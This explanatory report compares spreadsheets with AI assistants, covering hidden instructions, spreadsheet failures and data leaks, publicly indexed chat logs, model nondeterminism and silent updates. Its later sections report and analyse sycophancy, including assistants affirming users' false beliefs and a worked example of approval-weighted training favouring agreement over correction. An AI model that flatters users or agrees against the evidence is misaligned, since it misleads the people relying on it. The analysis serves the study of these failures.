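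Customising an assistant's tone could make its answers worse. Skjuve and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to affirm users' mistaken beliefs. Training alters the model itself, so asking for a friendly tone may not have the same effect.

About 70% of these customisers had revised their set-up after trying it, and one complained that the assistant still agreed with everything despite instructions to stop. Users can easily notice flattery, long-windedness or the wrong tone. But when a customised assistant gets a figure wrong in the requested tone and format, they see no such sign that the set-up needs revising.

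Skjuve and colleagues also cite *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* as evidence that customisation increases trust, but the university customised the chatbot in that study, so it is weak evidence about users who customise a chatbot themselves.

### One rule in a spreadsheet and in an assistant

Suppose an accounts manager wants to leave trivial purchases out of her monthly spending summary. In her spreadsheet, she writes =SUMIF(C2:C500,">=100"), which adds up only the amounts of £100 or more in rows 2 to 500 of column C. She also writes "ignore small invoices" in her assistant's standing instructions.

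The spreadsheet rule is in one cell of one file and is copied with the file. It always includes an invoice for £100 and leaves out one for £99.99, but its total can still be wrong. If a supplier refunds £5,000 and she enters it as −5,000, the formula leaves it out because −5,000 is less than 100, and her total is £5,000 too high. The formula also leaves out anything below row 500. Anyone who can read it can work out these consequences in advance.

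The user's standing instruction to leave out small invoices is in her account settings, separate from the invoices and the assistant's summaries. She never set a limit, so the model has to decide what "small" means each time. A £400 invoice might seem small beside a £90,000 one but large in a list of stationery orders. She was thinking of the monthly summary, but the instruction also applies to her other conversations. When she later asks which suppliers are still waiting for payment, the assistant may leave out those owed small amounts.

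"Ignore" is ambiguous as well. In a summary, it could mean leaving the invoices out of the list but keeping them in the total. An agent that handles her email might archive the invoices or leave them unpaid. She could avoid much of this ambiguity by writing, "In the monthly spending summary, leave out invoices under £100, and state how many you left out and their total."

| | Spreadsheet rule | Standing instruction |
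|---|---|---|
| Where it is stored | In one cell of the file | In the settings of her account |
| What fixes its scope | The limit and the range of cells in the formula | The model's reading of the words in each conversation |
| How to find it later | Select the total and read the formula | Search each place that can hold instructions, or ask the assistant |

A year later, she has moved to another job and her successor notices that a courier is missing from the summaries. The courier sent 60 invoices of £40 each, or £2,400 in all. In the spreadsheet, he can click on the total and see the limit of £100. He may not know why she chose that figure, but he knows what the rule does and can change it.

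The assistant's old summaries leave out the courier without explaining why. If he gives the same invoices to his own assistant, it will probably include the courier, because his account does not contain her instruction. He might reasonably conclude that her assistant had made a mistake, even though it had done what she asked.

If he can still open her account, he will have to check the general instructions, the stored memories, the instructions for each project and any custom assistants she used. He could also ask the assistant whether any of its instructions are about invoices, but in an ordinary chat it may not have access to an instruction she wrote for one project. If the company closed her account when she left, the instruction is probably gone, although the summaries it shaped are still in use.

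## How private tools become systems that others rely on

The accounts manager's successor inherited summaries that depended on a rule he couldn't see. Organisations inherit whole applications in the same way. Someone builds a tool for their own work, colleagues start using its results, and a few years later an important decision depends on the tool, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Prototypes that lasted for years

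People at APEX often wrote a program in APL as a prototype, a rough version meant to show whether an idea was worth pursuing. If it was, someone was supposed to rewrite the program in COBOL, which would make it cheaper to run. Rockart and Flannery found that this often didn't happen. One member of the support staff said that the word "prototype" often disguised "a quick and dirty system that ends up lasting years". Users who had paid for one version were reluctant to pay for a second, even if it would save them money later. Some also refused to give up the freedom to run and change the program whenever they liked.

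Some of these programs had become part of daily operations. One department had a clerk who did nothing but run standard inventory jobs in APL. Another program used the company's budget and performance plan to set sales targets for every region. One person had built and maintained it, and had left it undocumented. Analysts in the regions then wrote their own APL programs to extract the figures. These figures, broken down by branch, went into the systems that reported salespeople's bonuses. A failure anywhere in that chain would have left salespeople without the targets their pay depended on.

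APEX had standards for writing and documenting APL programs. According to several managers, the standards applied only to applications that were "critical to the business", and the user decided which ones were. As a result, hardly anyone followed them.

Even honest users were badly placed to decide whether an application was critical. Calling it critical meant more work for them, while much of the benefit would go to people who relied on its output. The right answer could also change. A sales model that one vice president consults is not critical at first, but becomes so when someone connects the bonus system to it. Its builder may not hear about the connection, or may see no reason to reconsider its status.

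The local experts had their own reasons to skip the standards. Colleagues valued them for quick results, and some groups advertised their services within their departments to keep demand up. Documentation and controls slowed projects, so the experts gave them little attention. Even when professional staff had built an application to the company's standards, they had to hand it over if the user insisted, and the user typically let the documentation go out of date.

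Rockart and Flannery do not describe any of these applications failing. The developer of an undocumented forecasting system told them that losing it would have "a tremendous impact", but the system was still running. Their interviews are good evidence that a large company had come to depend on such programs, but they do not show how often the programs broke down or what that cost.

### What 121 public failures have in common

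Thorne and Collins compiled a collection of spreadsheet failures that includes Fidelity's missing minus sign. They began with 101 cases from a public list of "horror stories" kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group and added 28 reported between mid-2024 and 2026. They had 121 cases left after removing duplicates, cases with no confirmed link to a spreadsheet and a few unusual entries, including a Babylonian clay tablet with copying errors.

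ChatGPT suggested a first set of groups. Thorne and Collins then went through the cases by hand, moving some and redefining the groups until each case was in exactly one of twelve categories. Some cases could have gone in another category. For example, they count Britain's failed competition for the West Coast rail franchise as a formula error, but it was also a failure of governance. The paper also has a few counting errors. It reports excluding ten of the 129 cases, which would leave 119, not 121, and one table gives five cases of deliberate manipulation while the list of cases has six. These errors don't affect the main pattern.

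| Period | All cases | Formula, data-entry and data-handling errors | Hidden or embedded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| 2010–2014 | 36 | 24 | 1 |
| 2015–2019 | 27 | 18 | 2 |
| 2020–2026 | 42 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 121 | 71 | 12 |

The 71 errors in the third column are mostly simple. In 2023, Virginia's alcohol authority sorted only part of the data when it ran a lottery with more than 40,000 entries. In 2026, a row shifted in the Excel file used to distribute state education money in California, and Sutter County received about $105 million instead of $25 million.

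Similar mistakes had very different consequences. In 2015, Snyder County in Pennsylvania found a spreadsheet error and learned it had about $330,000 more revenue than expected. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already in trouble. In Putney, a spreadsheet fault led officials to announce a total in the 2024 general election that was missing 6,558 votes. Thorne and Collins conclude that the harm depends less on the size of the error than on what people use the spreadsheet to decide. They did not rate the importance of all 121 spreadsheets, so the conclusion rests on selected examples, but it is hard to dispute, because a faulty total does no harm in a file that nobody uses.

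Some errors caused no trouble until circumstances changed. An error in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, until the finished building proved unsafe to open because of its ventilation. Fixing the problem cost £16 million. At the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction. After they left, nobody made the correction, and the 2026 race was about 37 metres short of its advertised 2,400 metres.

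The collection cannot show how often spreadsheets fail or which errors are most common in ordinary files. It includes a case only if somebody noticed the error, traced it to a spreadsheet and made it public, which favours serious failures and large institutions. It omits errors that companies quietly corrected and the many spreadsheets that caused no trouble. Thorne and Collins do mention one organisation that acted before a public disaster. The Williams Formula One team replaced a 20,000-cell workbook that ran its car-building process after the workbook had caused operational problems.

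Part of the rise in hidden-data cases may also be due to a more thorough search, since four of the eight cases since 2020 are among the 28 that Thorne and Collins added. Reporting rules may contribute too, because British public bodies have to report serious leaks of personal data to a regulator, whereas an organisation that finds a wrong formula can often keep it to itself.

### Files that contain more than they show

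A spreadsheet can do harm even when every figure in it is correct. In August 2023, someone made a freedom-of-information request to the Police Service of Northern Ireland for the number of officers and staff it had at each rank and grade. *Penalty Notice Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2024), issued by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes how the reply came to include the names of those officers and staff.

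An employee took a file of workforce records downloaded from the personnel system and made the requested table on a new sheet in the same Excel file. The employee then deleted every other sheet whose tab was visible. Excel shows only as many tabs as fit on the screen and marks the rest with three dots. The employee didn't know what the dots meant, so the sheet with the original records stayed in the file.

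The head of the team checked that the table was accurate and that it answered the question. The official handling the request tried to copy the table into a Word document, which would have left the records behind. The official couldn't get this to work and decided to send the Excel file as well. Communications staff looked at the file and approved it. The official then published it on a public website, where it remained for about two hours and 20 minutes. Six days later, the police said they were confident that dissident republicans had the data.

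The sheet identified 9,483 people. Thorne and Collins give 10,799, but the regulator and the Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Review of the PSNI data breach 8 August 2023* (2023) use the lower figure.

At least four people handled the file before it went out, and none of them spotted the extra sheet. They were checking the table, and either missed the dots or did not know what they meant. Their checklists did not mention hidden data, and the police had no guidance on using Excel at all. Repeated checking works only if each checker has some chance of finding the problem, so a fifth checker with the same instructions would probably have approved the file too. Once the file was public, police officers raised the alarm within about 100 minutes.

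The police told the ICO that staff had followed the procedure, and took no disciplinary action. The ICO set the fine at £5.6 million, then cut it to £750,000 under its policy of reducing penalties for public bodies.

Guidance might not have prevented the leak either. The Ministry of Defence had guidance that mentioned removing hidden data, according to the BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*, but it suffered a worse leak. In February 2022, one of its officials emailed a trusted contact outside the ministry a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The file appeared to cover about 150 applicants, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*, but the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) found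 that it had 33,345 lines of data about some 18,700 applicants, including contact details and, in some cases, family information. Thorne and Collins say the extra data was in hidden rows, while the BBC describes a hidden tab.

The ICO (2025) accepted that the official had meant to share the file and that the need was urgent. The mistake was sharing the additional data that came with it. Because the official had emailed the file to one person, there was no public page where someone might notice the problem. The ministry found out 18 months later, when details of ten people appeared on Facebook.

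The government obtained a court order that kept the leak secret for nearly two years and set up a resettlement scheme for people it considered at high risk. The ministry puts the cost of resettling 7,355 people under the scheme at about £850 million. The hidden data led to that cost but did not alone determine its size. An independent review in 2025 found it unlikely that the Taliban would target someone merely for being in the file, and called the scheme "an extremely significant intervention" for what might be a limited extra risk. The parliamentary Defence Committee attributed part of the cost to policy choices made in secret.

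In its July 2026 report, quoted in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*, the committee called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure" and blamed inappropriate tools, weak procedures and poor training. The ministry had taken on immigration casework in a hurry and was handling it with tools unsuited to data that could endanger lives if leaked. As at APEX, the tools had not changed when the work became critical. The problem also went beyond this one file, since the unit that handled these applications had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025.

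Spreadsheets can retain data in pivot tables, where it is less obvious than in a hidden sheet. A pivot table summarises a larger set of data and can keep a copy of it inside the file. Thorne and Collins describe how Blackpool Teaching Hospitals published spreadsheets, online for ten months, whose pivot tables still held personal data on thousands of staff. In November 2023, the regulator warned public bodies not to release original spreadsheets in response to information requests, but similar leaks continued. South Gloucestershire Council later published planning responses in a file whose hidden sheets exposed the details of 625 people.

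### Conversations that became public

In 2025, many users of three AI assistants also published more than they realised. All three products let people share conversations, but their buttons and explanations differed.

| Assistant | What the user did | What the product told them | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Created a link, then ticked an optional box, "Make this chat discoverable" | The chat could appear in web searches | More than 4,500 conversations in Google's index |
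| Grok | Pressed a share button, which created a link | Nothing about the chat becoming public | Between about 300,000 and 370,000 conversations in Google's index |
| Meta AI | Pressed a share button and posted the conversation | Unclear at first; later, that anyone could see the post | Posts in a public feed inside the app |

The ChatGPT figures come from Nolan (2025), *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*. For Grok, the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reports nearly 300,000 chats from its own search and more than 370,000 from a count by Forbes.

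Grok's users were in much the same position as the official at the Ministry of Defence. They sent a link to one person, or to themselves, with no notice on the screen that search engines could find it too. Forbes contacted two people whose conversations had appeared on Google, and neither had known. Two people are too few to show how common this was, but few users could have known without a notice.

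ChatGPT showed users a notice, and they had to tick a box that was empty by default. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, argues that users' confusion was reasonable, though some commentators could not understand it. To understand the box, a user had to know that anyone with a link can open a page even if search engines don't list it, and that ticking the box would let search engines list it. "Discoverable" is also a technical term. Hardly anyone would want a private chat on Google, so a user might assume that the box meant something else.

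He also says that people click through such boxes as fast as they can, which production bias would predict. This is one software developer's analysis, not a survey of the people who ticked the box, and some of them may have wanted an audience. But OpenAI said it removed the feature because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

Meta AI's notices changed during the year. In June 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a report that the share button did not show where a post would appear. CPO Magazine describes a pop-up the company had added, which appeared after people pressed the button, and the news site DIGIT quotes its warning that posts are "public and visible to everyone". By August, Willison thought the wording was clear. It is therefore unclear how many of the embarrassing posts came from people who had seen a clear warning. In July, the Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025)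 asked the company to contact people who had already posted and tell them how to delete the posts permanently, which a better pop-up would not do.

Google indexed roughly 65 to 80 times as many Grok conversations as ChatGPT conversations. We would expect a gap like this if Grok made every shared link searchable and ChatGPT did so only on request. But we can't use the ratio to compare the two designs fairly without knowing how many people used each share button.

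Removing a feature does not remove copies of what people have already shared with it. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages.

### Shadow AI and AI-built applications

The Grok conversations on Google included business details and at least one password, according to Nolan. Employees who put such material into an assistant their employer doesn't know about are using shadow AI. The employer can't ask for a leaked conversation to be removed because it doesn't know the conversation exists.

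Employers have long found it hard to keep track of spreadsheets. Thorne and Collins cite a 2013 paper that called end-user computing the "dark matter" of corporate IT, because it is widespread and IT managers see little of it. Shadow AI may be even harder to count, because employees who break a rule by using it have a reason to hide it.

AI-built applications are more like the programs at APEX, except that their number no longer depends on how much time the local experts have. The Hobart Cup's spreadsheet went wrong when the people who understood it left, and Thorne and Collins point out that with AI-written work, there may be nobody who understands it from the start. They expect AI to prevent some typing slips but to repeat its own mistakes consistently, so a wrong formula may be wrong everywhere. They base this on earlier tests of language models, some of them now old, rather than on the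 121 cases.

An AI-built application can also expose data that its builder never sees on the screen. A web page may show each visitor only their own records while the browser requests them directly from a database. Unless the database has rules that block requests for other people's records, outsiders can access them. Someone who tested the application by looking at the page would find nothing wrong, just as the police staff did with their table.

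A web application can also expose data to more people than a spreadsheet does, because it is online from the day its builder launches it. A hidden sheet exposes data only to people who receive the file, and the police records became public only when they were published on a website.

People can now also build private tools much faster. People at APEX already used APL to avoid the long wait for the central department, and with an AI assistant, a first version may take an afternoon. A manager who would once have needed to justify a project, or at least persuade a local expert to help, can start relying on a tool before anyone else knows about it.

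Access to live data is the biggest change. The police spreadsheet was a copy, so people who found it could read the records but could not alter the personnel system. An AI-built application, or the agent that builds it, may be connected to the original data, so a mistake can change or delete the original records. Professional programmers usually guard against this by working on a separate copy, but someone who has never worked as a programmer may not know to ask for one.

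AI-built applications may be easier to inherit than the programs at APEX in one respect. The local experts there left out documentation because it took time. An assistant can write documentation in minutes, or read undocumented code and explain to a successor what it does. But it can't recover information that was never in the code. The staff at the Hobart Cup kept their correction in their heads, so an assistant would not have found it even by reading every cell of the spreadsheet.

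## Why the same request can give different results

The design spreadsheet for the Edinburgh children's hospital had the same fault for years, but this consistency also makes spreadsheets repairable, because a wrong formula normally stays correct once somebody fixes it. Users can't count on a correction lasting with an AI assistant, which limits how far the lessons of end-user computing apply.

A formula is a fixed function, *y* = *f*(*x*), so it always gives the same output *y* for the same inputs *x*. The accounts manager's spending formula would leave out the £5,000 refund on every computer until someone read the formula and fixed it. A few spreadsheet functions, such as those for today's date or a random number, give changing results, but anyone reading a formula can see whether it uses one.

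An assistant's answer is one draw from a range of possible answers, some more likely than others:

*y* ~ P(*y* | *x*, *c*, *v*)

Here *x* is the request and *c* is the context, meaning everything else the model reads before answering, such as earlier messages, stored memories and documents. The version, *v*, covers both the model and the software around it. The same request can produce different answers even if *c* and *v* stay the same. Changing either one makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Users see the request and the answer but often only part of the context, and they may not know the version.

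### What a schema keeps out

Databases offer further protection through the schema, which lists the tables and columns and can also set rules for what each column accepts. Suppose a table of invoices requires the amount to be a number and the supplier to be on an approved list. If a clerk types "about forty pounds", or enters a supplier who isn't on the list, the database rejects it and shows an error, so the clerk learns of the mistake before anyone relies on the entry.

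A schema rejects only entries that break its rules. It would probably have accepted Fidelity's $1.3 billion gain, which was a valid number with the wrong sign. Spreadsheets are even less strict, because an ordinary cell accepts almost anything unless the builder has restricted it.

An assistant accepts almost any request and will usually reply even when the user gives a vague amount, names a supplier who doesn't exist or asks about the wrong year's figures. It may ask about the problem, but in the tests with deliberately vague requests, models mostly guessed.

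### Random sampling

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time.

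Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's answers repeatable, the same request often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

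The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The order of the additions inside a model can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

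*M-GATE* (2026) explains that at temperature 0, answers vary only at the few places where two options are nearly tied, while ordinary sampling can change an answer wherever the model is less than certain. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the difference in two small, older models. At temperature 0, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct, while at 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer.

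Different words often carry the same content. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, three times on the same 43 software requirements. The number of valid test cases changed for ten of the requirements, but the overall success rate stayed close to 96%, so the averages showed almost no variation.

### Being right every time

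*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variant in a question family right across repeated attempts, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On the corresponding measure that allowed four tries, all five scored 100%. The models were evidently capable of the tasks but did not succeed every time.

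Passing a family takes at least eight correct answers, because there are four variants and more than one attempt at each. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass at most 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the families. The actual average pass rate is higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. An assistant may therefore be almost perfectly reliable on one easy question and unreliable on another that looks just like it to the user.

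These rates would be too pessimistic for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so people who send only text would probably see fewer failures.

Small failure rates still matter when an agent carries out many steps in a row. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with these single-try scores can fail most multi-step tasks. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, the agent will fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. The same formula describes how errors accumulate across spreadsheet cells, except that the agent may fail at a different step each time.

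### Wording and order

Two descriptions of the same headache produced opposite advice in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones are less easily led into errors on questions with a definite answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from a law-school admission test. The leading models scored 97% to 99% whether they had no extra instructions, were told to act as an expert or had to answer in a fixed format. But those conditions changed only the instructions around each question, whereas the two headache descriptions gave different facts.

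Wording matters more when a request calls for judgement. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick the top 20 from one set of borderline genes, using two requests that meant nearly the same thing. Some models chose almost the same genes both times, while others chose lists with very little overlap. The requests differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been appropriate. But each request could give highly stable results when repeated word for word, so a user who tested it only that way would not have seen that the list depended on the wording.

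*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that this sensitivity persists in a different form. Later models may no longer need carefully chosen examples, but their responses can still vary with the phrasing, the requested format or the available tools.

Even the order of a list can affect a chatbot's answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations, through ordinary chat interfaces, to score 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 to +5. He asked twice a day for 30 days, always in a new chat. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because he shuffled the list every day. The effect is small, but few users would expect it.

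### Conversation, memory and retrieved documents

Vasilyev used new temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting the answers, but most people don't. Colleagues who send the same request rarely have the same context, which is why the accounts manager's assistant and her successor's could give different answers about the courier. A long conversation may also shift an assistant's answers towards opinions its user has expressed.

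There is little evidence on how much ordinary memory adds to the variation in results. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, reusing earlier answers slightly reduced variation for GPT-4o-mini, where the share of distinct outputs fell from 24% to 20%, and hardly changed it for Llama. But reusing an answer risks repeating any mistake in it.

Assistants that search the web or a company's files add what they find to the context. If someone revises the staff handbook, the answer to a question about parental leave should change. The answer may also change because the search found an old copy. Vasilyev cites a 2024 audit that tested three chatbots with requests based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. When the auditors submitted the same request in new chats, the accuracy of the answers varied for up to 53% of the requests. That figure combines every source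 of variation, so it doesn't measure how much came from search.

### Updates that users cannot see

Ordinary software changes as well, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that programmers who build on someone else's code normally choose when to adopt a new version and can test it first. An assistant's provider can change the service for all its users without asking them.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list what a provider can change: the model, the hidden instructions, the safety filters, the search component, or the routing of requests between models. They examined the public documentation of nine companies that let programmers connect to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but programmers can also use a general name, or alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. The alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the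 system behind it went through ten documented releases.

People who use the chat products know even less. Seven of the nine companies also ran a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version their chatbot was using. This lack of disclosure doesn't show how often the chatbots changed.

Vasilyev did find changes. In a single month, three services shifted in ways he could connect to a date or some other sign.

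| Chatbot | What changed in its answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, on six days | Comments were about 16% longer, and it rated proposed reforms as less contested | Nothing, unless the user asked how recent its knowledge was |
| Mistral, from 27 September 2026 | Comments became three to four times as long, and confidence fell by about one point out of five | A renamed option, then a missing one |
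| Claude Opus 5, on five days | Scores of zero rose from at most 2.5% to between 8% and 14%, and confidence fell by about half a point | Nothing |

Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after looking at the data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. So he also compared all the days before the next model's release with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. The cause is unknown.

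The overall judgements were more stable than they might appear from the table. Two different configurations asked on the same day gave an action opposite signs only about 4% of the time. Except for Mistral, a chatbot's scores generally differed less over 25 days than they did from the scores of another company's chatbot on the same day. Stable opinions can still be wrong, as Vasilyev says, and these questions had no answer key.

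Larger changes have occurred. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The best-known example is from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as supplied fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Part of that fall came from formatting marks the newer version put around its code. A person copying the code would have ignored them, but a tool that ran the reply automatically would have failed.

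Using the same model version may not be enough to get consistent results. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one version's behavior in June and August. At a low effort setting, the model used extended reasoning on 59% of runs in June and on none in August.

Many updates are improvements. In Potts and Sudhof's comparison, newer models failed far less often on the same requests. But an update that lowers the average failure rate can still break a task someone depends on, and that person may get no notice of the change.

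### What twenty correct runs show

A formula always gives the same result for the same input, so a tester has to try each input only once. If the spending formula gives the right total for March's invoices, it will do so every time. It may still be wrong for April, when there is a refund, so the tester has to choose different inputs carefully.

With an assistant, one correct run shows only that a correct answer is possible. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of runs. The chance of *n* independent correct runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

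*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 runs, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

| Correct runs in a row, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But 20 runs don't reliably distinguish a good assistant from a mediocre one, because an assistant that failed one time in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

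Because the same request can give different results, users can't easily tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose an assistant leaves an invoice out of one summary in five. The user notices, adds an instruction to include every invoice, and gets a correct summary. She will probably think she has fixed the problem, but even if her instruction did nothing, she had a four in five chance of getting a correct summary.

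The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. Twenty requests in one conversation aren't independent, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next request. An update to the assistant can invalidate the result, because the 20 runs tested a version the user no longer has. Someone who produces one summary a month would need almost five years to collect 59 runs, and the assistant would almost certainly have changed by then.

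*RADE* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a fixed set of test requests and running it again after every update, along with some new ones. It also defines a simple measure of how much has changed:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the new version gives a different type of outcome from the old one. If the type changes for 6 out of 200 requests, *D* is 3%, and testers should inspect those six. *D* doesn't count cases where a right answer becomes a wrong one, because both are answers, so testers also have to check the content.

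Some of the changes will be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites the 2023 research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which two runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A *D* of 3% might therefore mean the update changed nothing. To find out, a tester needs to run the old version twice before the update, because it may not be available afterwards.

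### Gene names and frozen models

Fixed software can surprise its users too. Thorne and Collins attribute 6 of their 121 spreadsheet failures to the limits of the software or to silent conversions. In a well-known example from genetics, Excel's default settings change MARCH1 and SEPT2, which were the names of two human genes, to the dates 1-Mar and 2-Sep. Researchers don't request this change and get no warning of it, so some published lists of genes have contained dates.

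But the conversion follows a rule. With the same settings, MARCH1 becomes a date every time, so one person could find the problem, explain it and tell others exactly which names to look for. In 2020, the committee that names human genes renamed MARCH1 and SEPT2 to MARCHF1 and SEPTIN2, which Excel does not convert. Microsoft later added a setting that turns such conversions off. A database column that accepted only text would have kept the original names intact. Excel's users were surprised because they did not know the rule, and once they learned it, they could avoid the problem permanently.

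With enough effort, an organisation can make an assistant behave much more like a fixed function. Thinking Machines Lab changed its software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on how many requests the server was handling, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate test, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can also keep the same version, hidden instructions and documents for as long as it likes.

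Someone using an ordinary chat product has few of these controls. Even programmers who connect directly to a model may not be able to remove all the variation. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic". Abraham and Bucknall add that temperature 0 reduces randomness within one version but does not keep that version available.

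Consistent answers can also be wrong. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and the model assigns a probability of 40% to the correct word and 60% to a wrong one. With ordinary sampling, about six runs in ten would give the wrong word, and a user who asked several times would probably notice the disagreement. At temperature 0, almost every run would give the wrong word, and asking again would make the user more confident in it.

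### Whether this is a new kind of artefact

Information-systems scholars have begun to argue that these differences make generative AI a distinct kind of technology. In *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 literature reviews and research agendas. They call generative AI "a qualitatively different class of digital artifacts" because it is probabilistic, generative and conversational, and they want researchers to develop design principles for probabilistic systems. Yet they interpret their findings through the socio-technical approach, which treats a technology and the organisation around it as parts of one system. The field was already discussing this approach in the 1970s, so in their view at least some of the older theory still applies.

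Riemer, Peter and colleagues (2025) reject two comparisons in the title of their Information Systems Journal editorial, *Generative AI Is Neither Just Another IT Artefact nor a Colleague*. Someone who thinks of an assistant as ordinary software will expect a correction to last, and someone who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to remember being corrected. The assistant will remember only if the product stores the correction and supplies it again.

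Nobody can read the rule an assistant follows, which is a better reason than randomness for calling assistants a new kind of artefact. Spreadsheets can also generate random numbers, and an organisation can remove most of the randomness from a model. Even if a frozen model gave the same summary every time, the accounts manager's successor would have no line to read like the one in her spreadsheet. The successor could learn how the model treats small invoices only by trying more of them.

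## When the assistant adapts to its user and acts for them

A spreadsheet total does not depend on what its user believes. Suppose the accounts manager's successor wrongly believes that courier costs fell last year. If he adds up the invoices in a spreadsheet, he will get the same total as a colleague who thinks costs rose. If he asks an assistant why costs fell, it may give reasons for a fall that never happened, or it may check the invoices and tell him that costs rose. An assistant can therefore reinforce a user's mistake or catch it, and an agent can act on the mistake before anyone notices.

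### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy includes flattery, but agreeing with a user against the evidence matters most for errors. Researchers have measured sycophancy as agreement with false claims, support for a user's side in a quarrel or in politics, and failure to question how someone has framed a request for advice (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026).

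Sycophancy comes partly from the way companies train assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model in training writes responses to a request, and the company scores them using several reward signals. One signal may reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either correct it or agree. The correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while agreement scores 0 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the correction earns (1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* and agreement earns 0.9*w*. Agreement scores higher once *w* exceeds two-thirds. These invented numbers show how a change in weights could turn a model that corrects people into one that agrees with them, even though nobody meant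 to reward false answers. If the company can't tell which response is accurate, the response with more approval scores higher at any weight.

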